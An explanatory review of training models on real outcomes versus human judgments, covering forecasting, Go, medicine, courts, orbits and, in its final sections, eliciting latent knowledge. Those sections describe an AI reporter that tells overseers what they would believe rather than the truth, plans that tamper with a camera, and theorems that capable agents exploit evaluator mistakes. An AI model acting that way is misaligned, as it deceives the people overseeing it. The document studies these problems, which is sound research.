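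Calibration transferred most widely. After training on news events, Chandak and colleagues' model was also better calibrated on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, and on two tests of academic knowledge and reasoning, none of which involves the future. The model seems to have learned something general about when its answers are likely to be wrong, and a developer could use that to have it answer "I don't know" more often. This is useful, but it's different from correcting a particular false belief. If the question were whether a contractor cut corners, better calibration might make the model less confident that the work was sound without giving it any better idea of what happened.

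This training does not always help with other question formats or when the model has search tools. In Chandak and colleagues' experiments, training only on open-ended questions did not improve answers to yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so they added some yes-or-no questions to the training data. Ye and colleagues used Chandak and colleagues' method to train GLM-4.5-Air on open-ended questions with fixed evidence, then gave it search tools. Its Brier score got worse on the Polymarket events, from 0.731 to 0.765, but improved on a second set of questions. It used the tools 8.3 times per forecast, while the original model used them 12.4 times. It had always received its evidence in advance, so training had never rewarded it for searching. The answer format may also have hurt its score, because the model gave a probability for only one answer and the researchers divided the rest evenly among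 the others.

### Leaked answers

A forecasting test on past events becomes less reliable when information from after the question date reaches the model, which can happen in many ways. Websites update articles without changing the date, and search engines rank pages using what people later found important. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. If someone asks in 2026 whether a mayor will resign before 2030, and the test includes the question because it was already settled before that date, the mayor has almost certainly resigned. Turtel and colleagues therefore tested only on questions whose original closing date had passed. They also had another model look for news stories containing information from after the question date, and removed the affected questions.

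Leaked answers damage training as well as testing. When Chandak and colleagues generated questions from news articles, over 40% of those they selected contained the answer, despite instructions to avoid this. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model's forecasts worse, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Once the leaks were removed, training improved the forecasts, and 10,000 carefully filtered questions worked better than 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

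The model's memory is another source of leaks. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, point out that a model doesn't need to search or reason about an event it already remembers. So developers can train it only on events after its pretraining data ends, a period of perhaps a year or two. If the economy is booming during that period, the model learns how often firms fail in a boom. Repeating questions adds to the problem, because the model learns the answers on the first pass. Turtel and colleagues saw severe overfitting when they repeated questions, so they used each one only once, in date order.

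Leaked answers are hardest to prevent when models search the live web. Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, removed pages with late dates, and had another model check each remaining result. The filter could still leak information. If it tends to block pages when there is news about the outcome, a blocked page suggests that something happened. Han and colleagues avoided all of these problems by asking about tomorrow, but this meant waiting for the answers.

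### One outcome per question

Even a clean answer to a single question is weak evidence about a probability. If an event had a 70% chance, a forecast of 95% scores better than a forecast of 70% whenever the event happens, which is most of the time. The 95% forecast scores so much worse when the event doesn't happen that the 70% forecast does better on average, but it takes many questions for this to show reliably. Xu et al. suggest that training on single outcomes may also encourage a model to write reasoning that explains what happened rather than reasoning that the evidence supported at the time.

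A model learns more from each outcome when it forecasts the same event on several dates. Ye and colleagues compared this with training on one date per event, using the same events and the same number of responses per update. Using several dates improved the Brier score from 0.668 to 0.626. The improvement was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead and only 0.017 for those made in the last three days. But the extra dates don't add independent outcomes. If a surprise decides an election, it affects the reward for every forecast of that election.

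Noise can also combine badly with a detail of the training algorithm. Standard GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation after subtracting the average, which is meant to keep the updates stable. Ye and colleagues show that with large groups this changes the target. Instead of the true probability $q(k)$ of outcome $k$, training aims for a probability proportional to

$$\frac{q(k)}{\sigma_k},$$

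where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the rewards when outcome $k$ happens. (A small constant in the full formula prevents division by zero.)

For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, it's possible to work out where this leads. If the model's forecasts are all close to $p$, the rewards vary in proportion to $1-p$ when the event happens and to $p$ when it doesn't. The new target $\tilde q$ then satisfies

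$$\frac{\tilde q}{1-\tilde q}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose the true probability is 70% and the model correctly says 70%. With the division, its target is 84%. Once the model says 84%, the target rises to 93%, and it keeps rising towards 100%. Without the division, the target stays at 70%.

This matches what happened in training. Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% after training with standard GRPO, but only 7.9% were without the division. In one response, the model reasoned about a press conference and then gave a probability of exactly zero that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times there. Removing the division also made some responses switch between English and Chinese or turn into gibberish, so the researchers added penalties for this. Ye and colleagues used Murphy's split to compare training with and without the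 division, and found that the division mostly damaged calibration and left resolution and accuracy about the same.

A simpler reason forecasts also drift towards 0% and 100% is that every recorded outcome is a 0 or a 1, so a model that recognizes individual training questions gets the best reward by giving extreme answers to them. Lee and colleagues regard such forecasts as a sign that the model isn't really searching and reasoning, and recommend stopping training early, among other measures.

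### Market prices

Because outcomes are noisy, a developer might prefer to train on market prices. A price of 70 cents on the dollar is a direct estimate of the probability, whereas the outcome is only "yes" or "no". But prices are human judgments, so a model that learns to match them perfectly will repeat the traders' mistakes.

Whether market prices or outcomes are better to train on depends on how many similar questions there are. Suppose certain events have a 70% chance, and traders always price them 10 percentage points too low. With one question, the price is the better guide, because a single outcome typically misses the true probability by 46 points. The frequency over $n$ outcomes typically misses by $46/\sqrt n$ points, which is less than 10 once there are more than 21 questions. Lee and colleagues reach the same conclusion from simulations, and recommend prices for rare kinds of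 event and outcomes for common ones. They also describe a compromise from earlier work, in which the developer treats a range of forecasts as correct, such as 60% to 75% when the price was 60% and the event happened.

Models can also use market prices as evidence. When Afifi and colleagues let models look up the market price, every model scored between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's 0.189, and none reliably beat it. Without the price, scores were worse by 0.055 to 0.075 for the commercial models and by about 0.04 for the small one, with or without training. These differences are several times larger than any training effect they measured, so which of two forecasting models scores better can depend on which one saw the price.

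This complicates the results from *FutureWorld*, where the search tool did not block prediction markets or betting sites. Han and colleagues acknowledge that such sites could give models a substantial advantage. Some of the improvement over the eight days may have come from learning to look up other people's forecasts. That is sensible for a forecaster, but if that happened, training on real outcomes partly taught the model to repeat what people expect. Looking up forecasts would not help with questions that nobody is betting on, such as one about a local library.

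### How AI forecasters compare with people

Claims that language models had matched the best human forecasters began to appear in 2024, and most did not hold up. Lee and colleagues list the usual faults as small samples, events the models could remember, and search results from after the event. Small samples can seriously mislead. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a forecaster whose forecasts contain a good deal of random noise beats a perfect forecaster in 24% of 50-question tournaments.

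ForecastBench, which keeps adding questions about events that haven't happened yet, is more reliable. In summer 2024, superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) had a combined Brier score of 0.096. The public's median forecast scored 0.121, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.122. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that by October 2025, AI models had overtaken the public, whose median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd. GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, still some way behind the superforecasters' 0.081.

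Complete forecasting systems do better than models on their own. In the autumn 2025 Metaculus Cup, Mantic's system beat the community's combined forecast and most of the professional forecasters. It used commercial models that, as far as Mantic knew, had no special training in forecasting. But *AI forecasting in 2026* ranks the best human forecasters above AI systems overall, and describes the systems as competitive with people who forecast regularly.

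Comparisons with prediction markets are less favourable. On the events of spring 2026, Ye and colleagues' trained model gave the actual outcome, on geometric average, about two-thirds of the probability the market gave it. This ratio was about half before training and about 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of the gap may reflect missing information, because the models could search only a news archive while traders could use any source. None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of autumn 2026, which may have narrowed the gap.

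A model's forecasts can be less accurate than market prices and still contain information that the prices lack. Turtel and colleagues simulated one small bet on each of their 1,265 questions, buying "yes" when the model's probability was above the market price and "no" when it was below. After fees of one cent per bet, bets based on the trained model's forecasts would have made $52 and those based on o1's would have made $39, although both models had worse Brier scores than the market prices.

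## Comparing human judgments with what happened in medicine, courts, games and research

In some fields, records contain both human judgments and outcomes, so researchers can train a model on either and compare the results. The record of a Go game contains the players' moves and the winner, and a patient's file may contain a radiologist's opinion of a knee X-ray and the patient's own report of pain. In Go, a model trained on outcomes overtook human judgment within a day, but forecasting models trained on outcomes still did worse than market prices, which reflect human judgment.

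### Moves and winners in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. Its developers had first trained it to predict human experts' moves and then improved it through games against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and trained without any human games.

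AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a board position and gives each possible move $a$ a probability $p_a$. It also gives a number $v$ between −1 and 1 for how likely the current player is to win. Before each move, the program uses the network to explore 1,600 possible continuations, and the moves it explores most get the highest values in a second, usually better, set of probabilities $\pi_a$. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, so $z$ is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then reduces

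$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a,$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term moves $v$ towards the actual result, and the second moves $p$ towards the moves that the search preferred. The improved network then plays the next round of games.

For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on amateur games from an online server. The target for $p$ was the move a person had played, and $z$ was the winner of the game, so this network learned from both human judgments and outcomes, with a separate output for each. They then tested the networks on professional games.

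| | Trained on human games | Self-play, 3 days | Self-play, larger network, 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.180 |

The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-play networks were better at predicting who would win. (These results come from the paper's data tables. A sentence in its main text reverses the second one.) The error in predicting the winner is the same as a Brier score, so answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The human-trained network's error was 0.043 lower than that, and the smaller self-play network's was 0.073 lower.

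The self-play program was also much stronger. It overtook the human-trained one within 24 hours, and after three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

Differences in training complicate the comparison of winner predictions. When training on human games, Silver and colleagues gave predicting the winner only a hundredth of the usual weight, because otherwise the network tended to memorize results. Memorization was less of a problem in self-play, which produced 4.9 million games in three days. The human-trained network may also have done worse because it trained on amateur games and was tested on professional ones, as its error on new amateur games was only 0.185. But AlphaGo Zero trained on no human games at all, so what it learned from self-play clearly carried over to games between people.

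Comparing AlphaGo Master with AlphaGo Zero comes closer to testing whether human data helps at the start. Master used the same network design and learning algorithm as Zero, but its training began with human games. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, and the larger version of Zero beat it 89–11. Master also used some hand-written Go knowledge, so its loss can't be attributed to the human games alone. Still, a program evidently doesn't need human games to reach that level.

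AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals commonly play, and later favored variations they hadn't known. But it was slow to learn "ladders", capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, which human players learn early. Training on a few human games might have helped it learn them sooner.

Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) applied a similar method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In all of these games, a program can apply the rules exactly and play millions of games to the end, while a council can build only a few libraries to learn which ones finish on time.

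### Pain that radiologists' grades didn't explain

Osteoarthritis damages the joints, and radiologists grade its severity in the knee from X-rays. Some groups of patients report more pain than others whose knees have the same grade. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or the grades might miss something visible in the X-ray. To investigate, Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from their X-rays.

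The review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes training the network on data from 2,877 people aged 45 to 79 who had osteoarthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it. The researchers validated the network on another 1,295 people. The network also learned to predict 19 features of the X-ray, such as those radiologists look for. As in Go, the two kinds of training target had separate outputs, so the network didn't average a radiologist's opinion with a patient's pain.

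The measure of disparity was the difference in average pain between two groups after adjusting for severity. Suppose one group reports 10 points more pain than another. If the difference is still 9 points among knees with the same radiologist's grade, the grade accounts for 10% of the disparity. If the difference is 5 points among knees for which the network predicts the same pain, the network's prediction accounts for 50%.

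*Assessing Pain Research*, a review of methods for studying pain, reports that the network explained roughly five times as much of the racial disparities in pain as traditional measures did, and predicted patients' pain 61% better. The network had only the image to work from, which suggests that the X-rays contained signs of pain that the standard grades left out.

Reported pain is a person's statement, but it counts as outcome data on how much the knee hurts because the person reporting it feels the pain. It would be weaker evidence about damage to the joint. People may also differ in what they call severe pain, and if those differences vary by group, they become part of what the model is trained to predict.

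An X-ray might also reveal which group a patient belongs to. The network could then predict more pain for everyone in that group without finding anything in the knee. This explanation would be less plausible if the network's predictions also distinguished more painful from less painful knees within the same group.

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* presents the study by Pierson and colleagues as novel because they built their algorithm specifically to remedy a health disparity. *Assessing Pain Research* calls the result uncommon, since machine learning in health care more often risks preserving or increasing such disparities.

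### Choosing between two research ideas

Researchers often have to judge which of two methods is more promising before they run an experiment, and the results later show which did better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, language models that had not been trained on such results were no better than chance at predicting the better method. The paper also reports how a model performed after being trained on them.

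They collected pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. The correct answer was the idea that had done better on more of the tests. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585 others, each with at least one idea published after the model's training data ended. Accuracy rose from just over 51% to 77%.

The improvement depended heavily on the starting model. Fine-tuning the older GPT-3.5-turbo on the same pairs raised its accuracy only from 45.0% to 53.7%. If the 6,000 answers had contained everything a model needed, the older model should have gained more. GPT-4.1 probably already had much of the relevant knowledge from pretraining, and fine-tuning on the results trained it to use that knowledge for this task. This fits the more optimistic view of what GPT-3 had learned about medicine.

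Part of the improvement may have come from the model learning to ignore the order of the ideas. The researchers asked each question twice with the order swapped, and counted the answer as wrong unless the model chose the same idea both times. A model that chose at random each time would score 25%, so a score near 50% is better than chance. For example, a model that was consistent on 70% of pairs and right about 73% of those would score 51%.

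Training on written explanations didn't help. The researchers had GPT-4.1 produce explanations, kept those that ended in the right answer, and trained the model on them. Its accuracy was about 48%. They suspect most of the explanations were unsound. This is plausible because a model that is right about half the time will produce many bad arguments for correct answers.

The researchers recruited 25 experts in language research and gave them 45 pairs of ideas. Five experts judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the trained system, which could also look up earlier papers, was right on 29 (64.4%). With only 45 pairs, the system's score has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Counting only the best expert on each topic, identified after the fact, gives 27 correct answers, two fewer than the system. The results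 are good evidence that experts find this judgment hard, but the size of the system's lead remains very uncertain.

Papers usually report that their own method won, so a model could do well on such a test just by favouring the newer idea. But the system was about as accurate when the older idea had won. It also remained accurate when the researchers added the names of famous laboratories to the description of the losing idea, although it had a slight bias towards longer descriptions.

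All the training answers came from published papers, and a team has less reason to publish a new method that loses. The researchers therefore tested the system on 35 unpublished ideas that other people had already put into practice. It was right 63.6% of the time, well below its 77% on published work. The lower accuracy may be due to the selection of published results, or the unpublished ideas may have been harder to compare.

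*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar benefit from training on the results of public leaderboards, which rank methods by their test scores. Small models fine-tuned on these results matched or beat frontier models at comparing ideas. The work covers only language research and doesn't yet show that choosing ideas this way leads to better research.

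### What a program does when it runs

Software comes with many descriptions written by people, which anyone can check by running the program. To build the Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion weights, Meta's developers needed to run thousands of software projects. *CWM* (2025) notes that set-up instructions written for people can be inaccurate. People have little incentive to keep them up to date, whereas an automated set-up script fails visibly when it is wrong. One of the team's two methods for getting the projects running therefore reused the scripts that the projects already had for automatic testing.

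An ordinary language model learns code as text. Meta's developers also trained one of their models on execution traces, which record what each line of a program does. If a program sets `x` to 3 and then doubles it, the trace records that `x` is 3 after the first line and 6 after the second. The model learns to predict these values from the code. Training can still use the usual next-token loss, but the tokens being predicted depend on what the computer did. The developers collected traces of more than 120 million Python functions.

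They also recorded 3 million attempts by AI agents to fix bugs or restore missing parts of programs, including the computer's response to each command. They kept the failed attempts because the purpose was to learn how the computer responds, and training only on successful attempts would have left out many of its responses to bad commands.

The traces have a rigid format with special tokens, which could act as a source marker. The developers therefore had another model rewrite traces as plain-language explanations, and discarded any explanation whose final result disagreed with the actual run. This produced about 75 million explanations, which the developers hoped would help the model use its knowledge of execution in other tasks.

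The finished model scored 94.3% on CruxEval Output, a test of predicting what short programs return, and 68.6% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. It also had extensive reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics, so these scores alone don't measure how much the traces contributed. *CWM* includes an example in which the model writes a solution, predicts its output on some test inputs and compares the predictions with what the program returns. The developers hadn't trained it directly to do this. Because they chose the example, it is evidence that the model can do this but little evidence of how often it does.

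### Defendants whom judges detained

Execution traces have an advantage over most outcome records because a developer can choose which programs to run. In courts, the judge's decision determines which outcomes anyone will see. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has to consider whether the defendant would commit another crime, but the court can find out only if the judge releases the defendant. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) had to deal with this problem when they compared judges' decisions with an algorithm's predictions.

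Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical files. Half of them are calm in court and half are agitated, but nobody writes this down. If released, 20% of the calm defendants and 60% of the agitated ones would reoffend. The judge notices the difference and mostly releases the calm ones.

| | Released | Reoffended | Detained | Would have reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 450 | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| Agitated | 50 | 30 | 450 | 270 |
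| All | 500 | 120 | 500 | 280 |

In the court's records, 24% of released defendants with this file reoffended. A model trained on those records will give that probability for every such defendant, but 40% of the whole group would reoffend if released, including 56% of those the judge detained. If the court used the model to release everyone with a predicted risk below 30%, it would release all 1,000 and expect 240 to reoffend, but 400 would.

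Collecting more records of the same kind would only increase the model's confidence in the 24% figure. Without further assumptions, the records show only that the figure for all 1,000 defendants lies between 12%, if none of the detained defendants would have reoffended, and 62%, if all of them would have. The error also grows with the judge's skill. A judge who released defendants at random would leave unbiased records, while the records of one who released only the calm defendants would show a risk of 20%.

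Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that some judges release more people than others. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants while a strict one releases 60. A researcher can start with the lenient judge's 90, all of whose outcomes are known, and remove the 30 whom the model rates as riskiest. The researcher can fairly compare the remaining 60 with the strict judge's 60. This tests the model without guessing what any detained defendant would have done, but it provides no information about the 10 whom even the lenient judge detained.

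The council's completion records have a similar gap, because they include only projects the council approved. If its officers rejected the plans that looked most likely to run late, the records will make the remaining kinds of project look safer than they would be without that screening.

### When cost stands in for need

An outcome record can also be complete and accurate but measure something other than what we want to know. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied an algorithm used to allocate health resources, which measured medical need by the cost of a patient's care. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* cites their finding that measures such as cost may put Black patients at a disadvantage.

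Suppose two patients are equally ill and each needs $10,000 of care in a year. One lives near a clinic and gets all of it. The other has trouble getting appointments and gets only $6,000 of it. A model trained on costs could predict both figures perfectly. If a hospital offers extra help to everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, it will help only the patient who already gets enough care. The other patient would qualify only if they were ill enough to need more than $13,300 of care.

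Better cost predictions wouldn't solve this, because the model already predicts cost correctly. A hospital bill accurately records what the hospital charged, but it is a poor measure of illness when equally ill patients receive different amounts of care. A developer who wanted to predict need would have to find records that reflect it more directly, such as test results or later complications, and check whether those also depend on who gets to see a doctor.

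The knee study changed the training target for much the same reason, and it had a record of what patients felt. But for many conditions, the bill may be the only thing the hospital recorded for every patient.

### Correct orbits without the law of gravity

Even when the records are complete and measure the right thing, a model may predict them without learning what produced them. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse, which let him predict its position very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

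$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}.$$

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model trained on orbits would learn Newtonian mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a model with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions, even in solar systems it hadn't trained on.

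They then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet. If it had been using something like Newton's law, a small amount of training should have been enough. They gave it the correct forces for 1% of the points in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. After fine-tuning the model on a larger set, they had a program search for the formula that best described its predicted forces. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was

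$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)),$$

which doesn't include the distance at all. When Vafa and colleagues gave a simpler model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law.

The model's lack of information about the planets' masses may have made the test unfair, but it can't fully explain the failure. Although the force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, that mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star. Learning the mass would therefore have done little to improve the model's predictions, and the model had little chance of inferring it from the positions. But Vafa and colleagues also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and it still produced a wrong formula. And in the test on our solar system, they rescaled the forces along each orbit, which removes the effect of the planet's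 mass.

The researchers found something similar in Othello, a board game in which the legal moves depend on the arrangement of the pieces. Models trained on lists of moves nearly always chose legal ones. When the researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, its reconstruction was often wrong but still allowed the correct set of legal moves. Different boards can allow the same moves, and the training had rewarded the model only for predicting which moves could come next.

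Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that some of the failure came from how Vafa and colleagues set up their model. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token, so at the start of training the model treated neighbouring positions as no more related than distant ones. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added noise to past positions during training, so that the model learned to handle its own small errors. These changes improved the model's predictions, but it still didn't learn Newton's laws.

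What mattered most was how far back the model could look. With 100 past positions, its internal activity contained almost exact values for the shape of the ellipse and only rough ones for the force. With two past positions, the reverse was true. A standard approximation helps explain why. If $\vec r_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, $\vec a_t$ its acceleration and $\Delta t$ the time between steps, then

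$$\vec r_{t+1}\approx 2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}+\vec a_t\,(\Delta t)^2.$$

A model that has only the planet's last two positions needs just the acceleration (the force divided by the planet's mass) to predict the next one, so it has to work that out. A model with a long history can instead fit an ellipse and follow the curve. The ellipse gave better predictions because it was less sensitive to noise, so rewarding accurate predictions would favour Kepler's solution over Newton's in this experiment.

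Liu and colleagues shortened the model's memory because they knew that Newton's law needs only two positions, and they knew to look for force inside the network. A developer training a model on completion dates wouldn't know which restriction to impose or which hidden cause of delay to look for. Liu and colleagues also made the problem easier by giving every star the same mass. With stars of different masses, two positions wouldn't be enough to work out how strongly a star pulls on its planet, so the shorter memory could make the right answer impossible to learn.

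## Answering truthfully and predicting the answer a person would give

A model can predict orbits almost perfectly without using Newton's law. Similarly, a model can get every training question right by predicting what a person would say, without reporting what it has worked out about the world, as long as people know the answers. People may not know whether a contractor cut corners, so the two methods could give different answers to the council's question.

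### A diamond and a camera

The example of the camera pointed at a diamond comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021). In their version, an AI system runs the vault. Its predictor takes the camera's pictures so far and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The owners watch the predicted video and approve the plan if the diamond looks safe. But some plans are too complicated for them to follow, and such a plan might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor has to take the tampering into account to get the video right, so it contains information that the owners need but can't see on the screen.

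To get that information out, a developer could add a second part, the reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. The developer would train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure what happened, and hope that it also answers correctly about complicated ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training could produce. The direct translator reports the predictor's estimate of the facts in human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

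| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber takes it and puts a picture of the room in front of the lens | The diamond | No | Yes |

People watching the video can label only the first two rows reliably. Both reporters answer those rows correctly, so they have the same loss, and a million more examples of the same kind would not make the loss favor either one.

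The problem is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), and it covers only information the model has already inferred. If the predictor has not inferred that the diamond is gone, even an honest reporter will answer that it is there.

### Why a model might learn to predict people

Paul Christiano gave two reasons in 2021 to expect the human simulator. One is that a model that predicts the world must also predict people, so it already contains a description of how they would answer. The simulator only has to look up that description, while the direct translator needs extra rules that connect the model's internal quantities with words such as "diamond" and "safe".

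He compared the two by counting the bits needed to describe them. In his illustration, both use a model of the world that takes a trillion bits. Looking up what a person would say adds 1,000 bits, while translating the world model honestly into answers adds 10,000. If each extra bit halves the chance that training finds a model, the one that predicts a person's answer starts out $2^{9000}$ times as likely. He made up the numbers, but a difference that is tiny relative to the whole model could still decide which one training finds.

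The other reason is that people make mistakes. If a person labels a convincing fake as the diamond, the simulator reproduces the label and the translator doesn't, so the simulator gets the lower loss.

Both reasons seem to apply strongly to language models, because they are pretrained to predict what people write. They already have the means to simulate people before anyone asks them a question.

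But according to *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a post that grew out of work with Christiano, it is quite plausible that a simple preference for short descriptions would favor honest answering and predicting human answers about equally. A model of the world that includes people must contain a lot about how they use language, and an honest translator could reuse that information. This argument would fail if the model represented people only as collections of neurons, because the meanings of words would then be hard to find. It would also fail if people's way of reasoning, with all its errors, were the easiest thing to copy.

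### Simple and complex labels

Christiano proposed collecting labels by two processes. The simple process is to ask a person. The complex process is to gather camera footage, answers from many people and records of what computer programs did, and then make the best possible effort to find the right answer, perhaps with help from other AI systems. The developer trains the model on many questions where the simple process is right, plus some where the complex process has shown the simple one to be wrong. A model that predicts the simple process's answers gets those extra questions wrong, so training rules it out.

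This is close to adding outcome data to human answers, and it has the same weakness, because a model can also fit all the labels by predicting the complex process. In Christiano's illustration, predicting that process takes 2,000 bits, still far fewer than the 10,000 for honest translation.

So he added a step meant to make honesty cheaper. The model gives two answers to each question, one that developers will use and one that predicts what a person would say, and the two must agree wherever the simple process is reliable. If the model already has rules for putting facts into words, this requirement reveals a lot about how people talk, and the model's description of people can be shorter. Suppose it saves the full 10,000 bits. With $N$ for the trillion-bit model of the world, the total for honest translation plus predicting a person is

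$$N+10{,}000+1{,}000-10{,}000=N+1{,}000,$$

compared with $N+2{,}000$ for a model that predicts the complex process in both answers. The honest model wins, but only under assumptions that Christiano himself considered very optimistic.

The follow-up post describes several ways the saving can disappear. The method divides the model's description into two parts, and choosing where to divide it may also take bits. A dishonest model can also save bits by meeting another requirement, such as having a logically consistent picture of the world. If that requirement already determines much of how language works, honest translation saves fewer additional bits.

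Another problem was that checking agreement on the training data gave the model free information about those data. The post's revised method checked every possible question, but it had to exempt questions that people couldn't understand. A model could then describe people as understanding nothing, which would exempt every question. The post calls this problem "rocks for brains" and describes it as basically fatal to that version.

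Better labels have a similar limit in the vault example. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool a second person who is watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find, and the operator exploits one that the observer hasn't thought of. The observer sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that simulates the observer gets the answer wrong. A reporter that simulates someone who checks all hundred weaknesses gets it right, but will still be wrong when an AI system exploits a weakness that no person understands.

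### When the evaluator makes mistakes

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn these arguments into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They replace the human simulator with the more general evaluation simulator, which predicts how a human or machine evaluator will judge an answer.

Let $Y$ be the true answer, $E$ the evaluator's answer and $x$ everything the model can observe. The model earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches $E$ and 0 otherwise. The two ways of answering are then

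$$D_{\text{honest}}=\arg\max_y P(Y=y\mid x),\qquad D_{\text{sim}}=\arg\max_y P(E=y\mid x),$$

where $\arg\max_y$ picks the value of $y$ with the highest probability. An honest answer is the model's best guess, so it can be wrong. In their example, a football referee who follows a linesman with a 99% record is honest even on the occasion when the linesman is mistaken.

The evaluator makes a learnable mistake when $D_{\text{sim}}$ and $D_{\text{honest}}$ differ, meaning that the model's observations are enough to predict that the evaluator will probably give the wrong answer. An agent is robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward under every change to its environment. The theorem is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is the evaluation simulator.

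The reward depends on $E$, so $D_{\text{sim}}$ is the answer that gets the highest reward, and a fully capable agent gives it even when its own best guess is different. It is harder to show that such an agent has a better guess. For this, Friedl and colleagues rely on an earlier result that an agent this capable must have learned an accurate causal model of its environment. That result assumes that the agent's answers affect nothing in the environment except its reward.

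Random mistakes do less harm. If an engineer mislabels one program in ten at random, the most likely label is still the correct one, so a model that gives a single best guess still earns the most reward by answering truthfully. But a model trained to predict the probability of each label can learn the engineer's errors even when they are random. If a program has a 95% chance of being correct, the model would estimate the chance that the engineer labels it "correct" as $0.95\times0.9+0.05\times0.1=86\%$.

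The other theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training procedure does not favor any of the agents that are capable on the training data over the others, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. Giving the true answer and giving the evaluator's answer earn the same reward throughout training, so an agent that does either looks perfect.

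Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. Suppose that, of 1,000 programs, 600 are correct, 350 have obvious bugs and 50 have subtle bugs that the engineer always misses. Automatic tests catch all the bugs except ten of the subtle ones. The table shows how many training labels each kind of model would match.

| Training labels | Honest model | Model that predicts the engineer | Model that predicts the tests |
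|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's, for all 1,000 programs | 950 | 1,000 | 960 |
| The engineer's, for the 950 without subtle bugs | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| Test results, for all 1,000 programs | 990 | 960 | 1,000 |
| Test results, leaving out the ten missed bugs | 990 | 950 | 990 |

When the engineer labels everything, the simulator scores best. Leaving out the subtle bugs makes every label correct but only produces a tie. Running the tests is an improvement because it rules out the model that predicts the engineer. But a model that predicts the test results now scores best, assuming it can recognize the bugs the tests miss, and the last row is another tie.

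The theorem about learnable mistakes describes agents that get the highest possible reward, which real models often don't get. If only one program in 1,000 had a bug that the engineer missed, a model that answered truthfully would disagree with the engineer's label on only that program, and the difference might be too small to affect what the model learns.

The theorem about perfect labels needs even more careful reading, because its conclusion is close to its premise. If a procedure may produce any capable agent, it may produce a bad one. Friedl and colleagues also define indifference partly by what the developers know, so a procedure that strongly favoured honesty would still count as indifferent if the developers had no way of knowing that it did. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee based on behaviour alone, but leaves open whether the simulator is likely or extremely unlikely.

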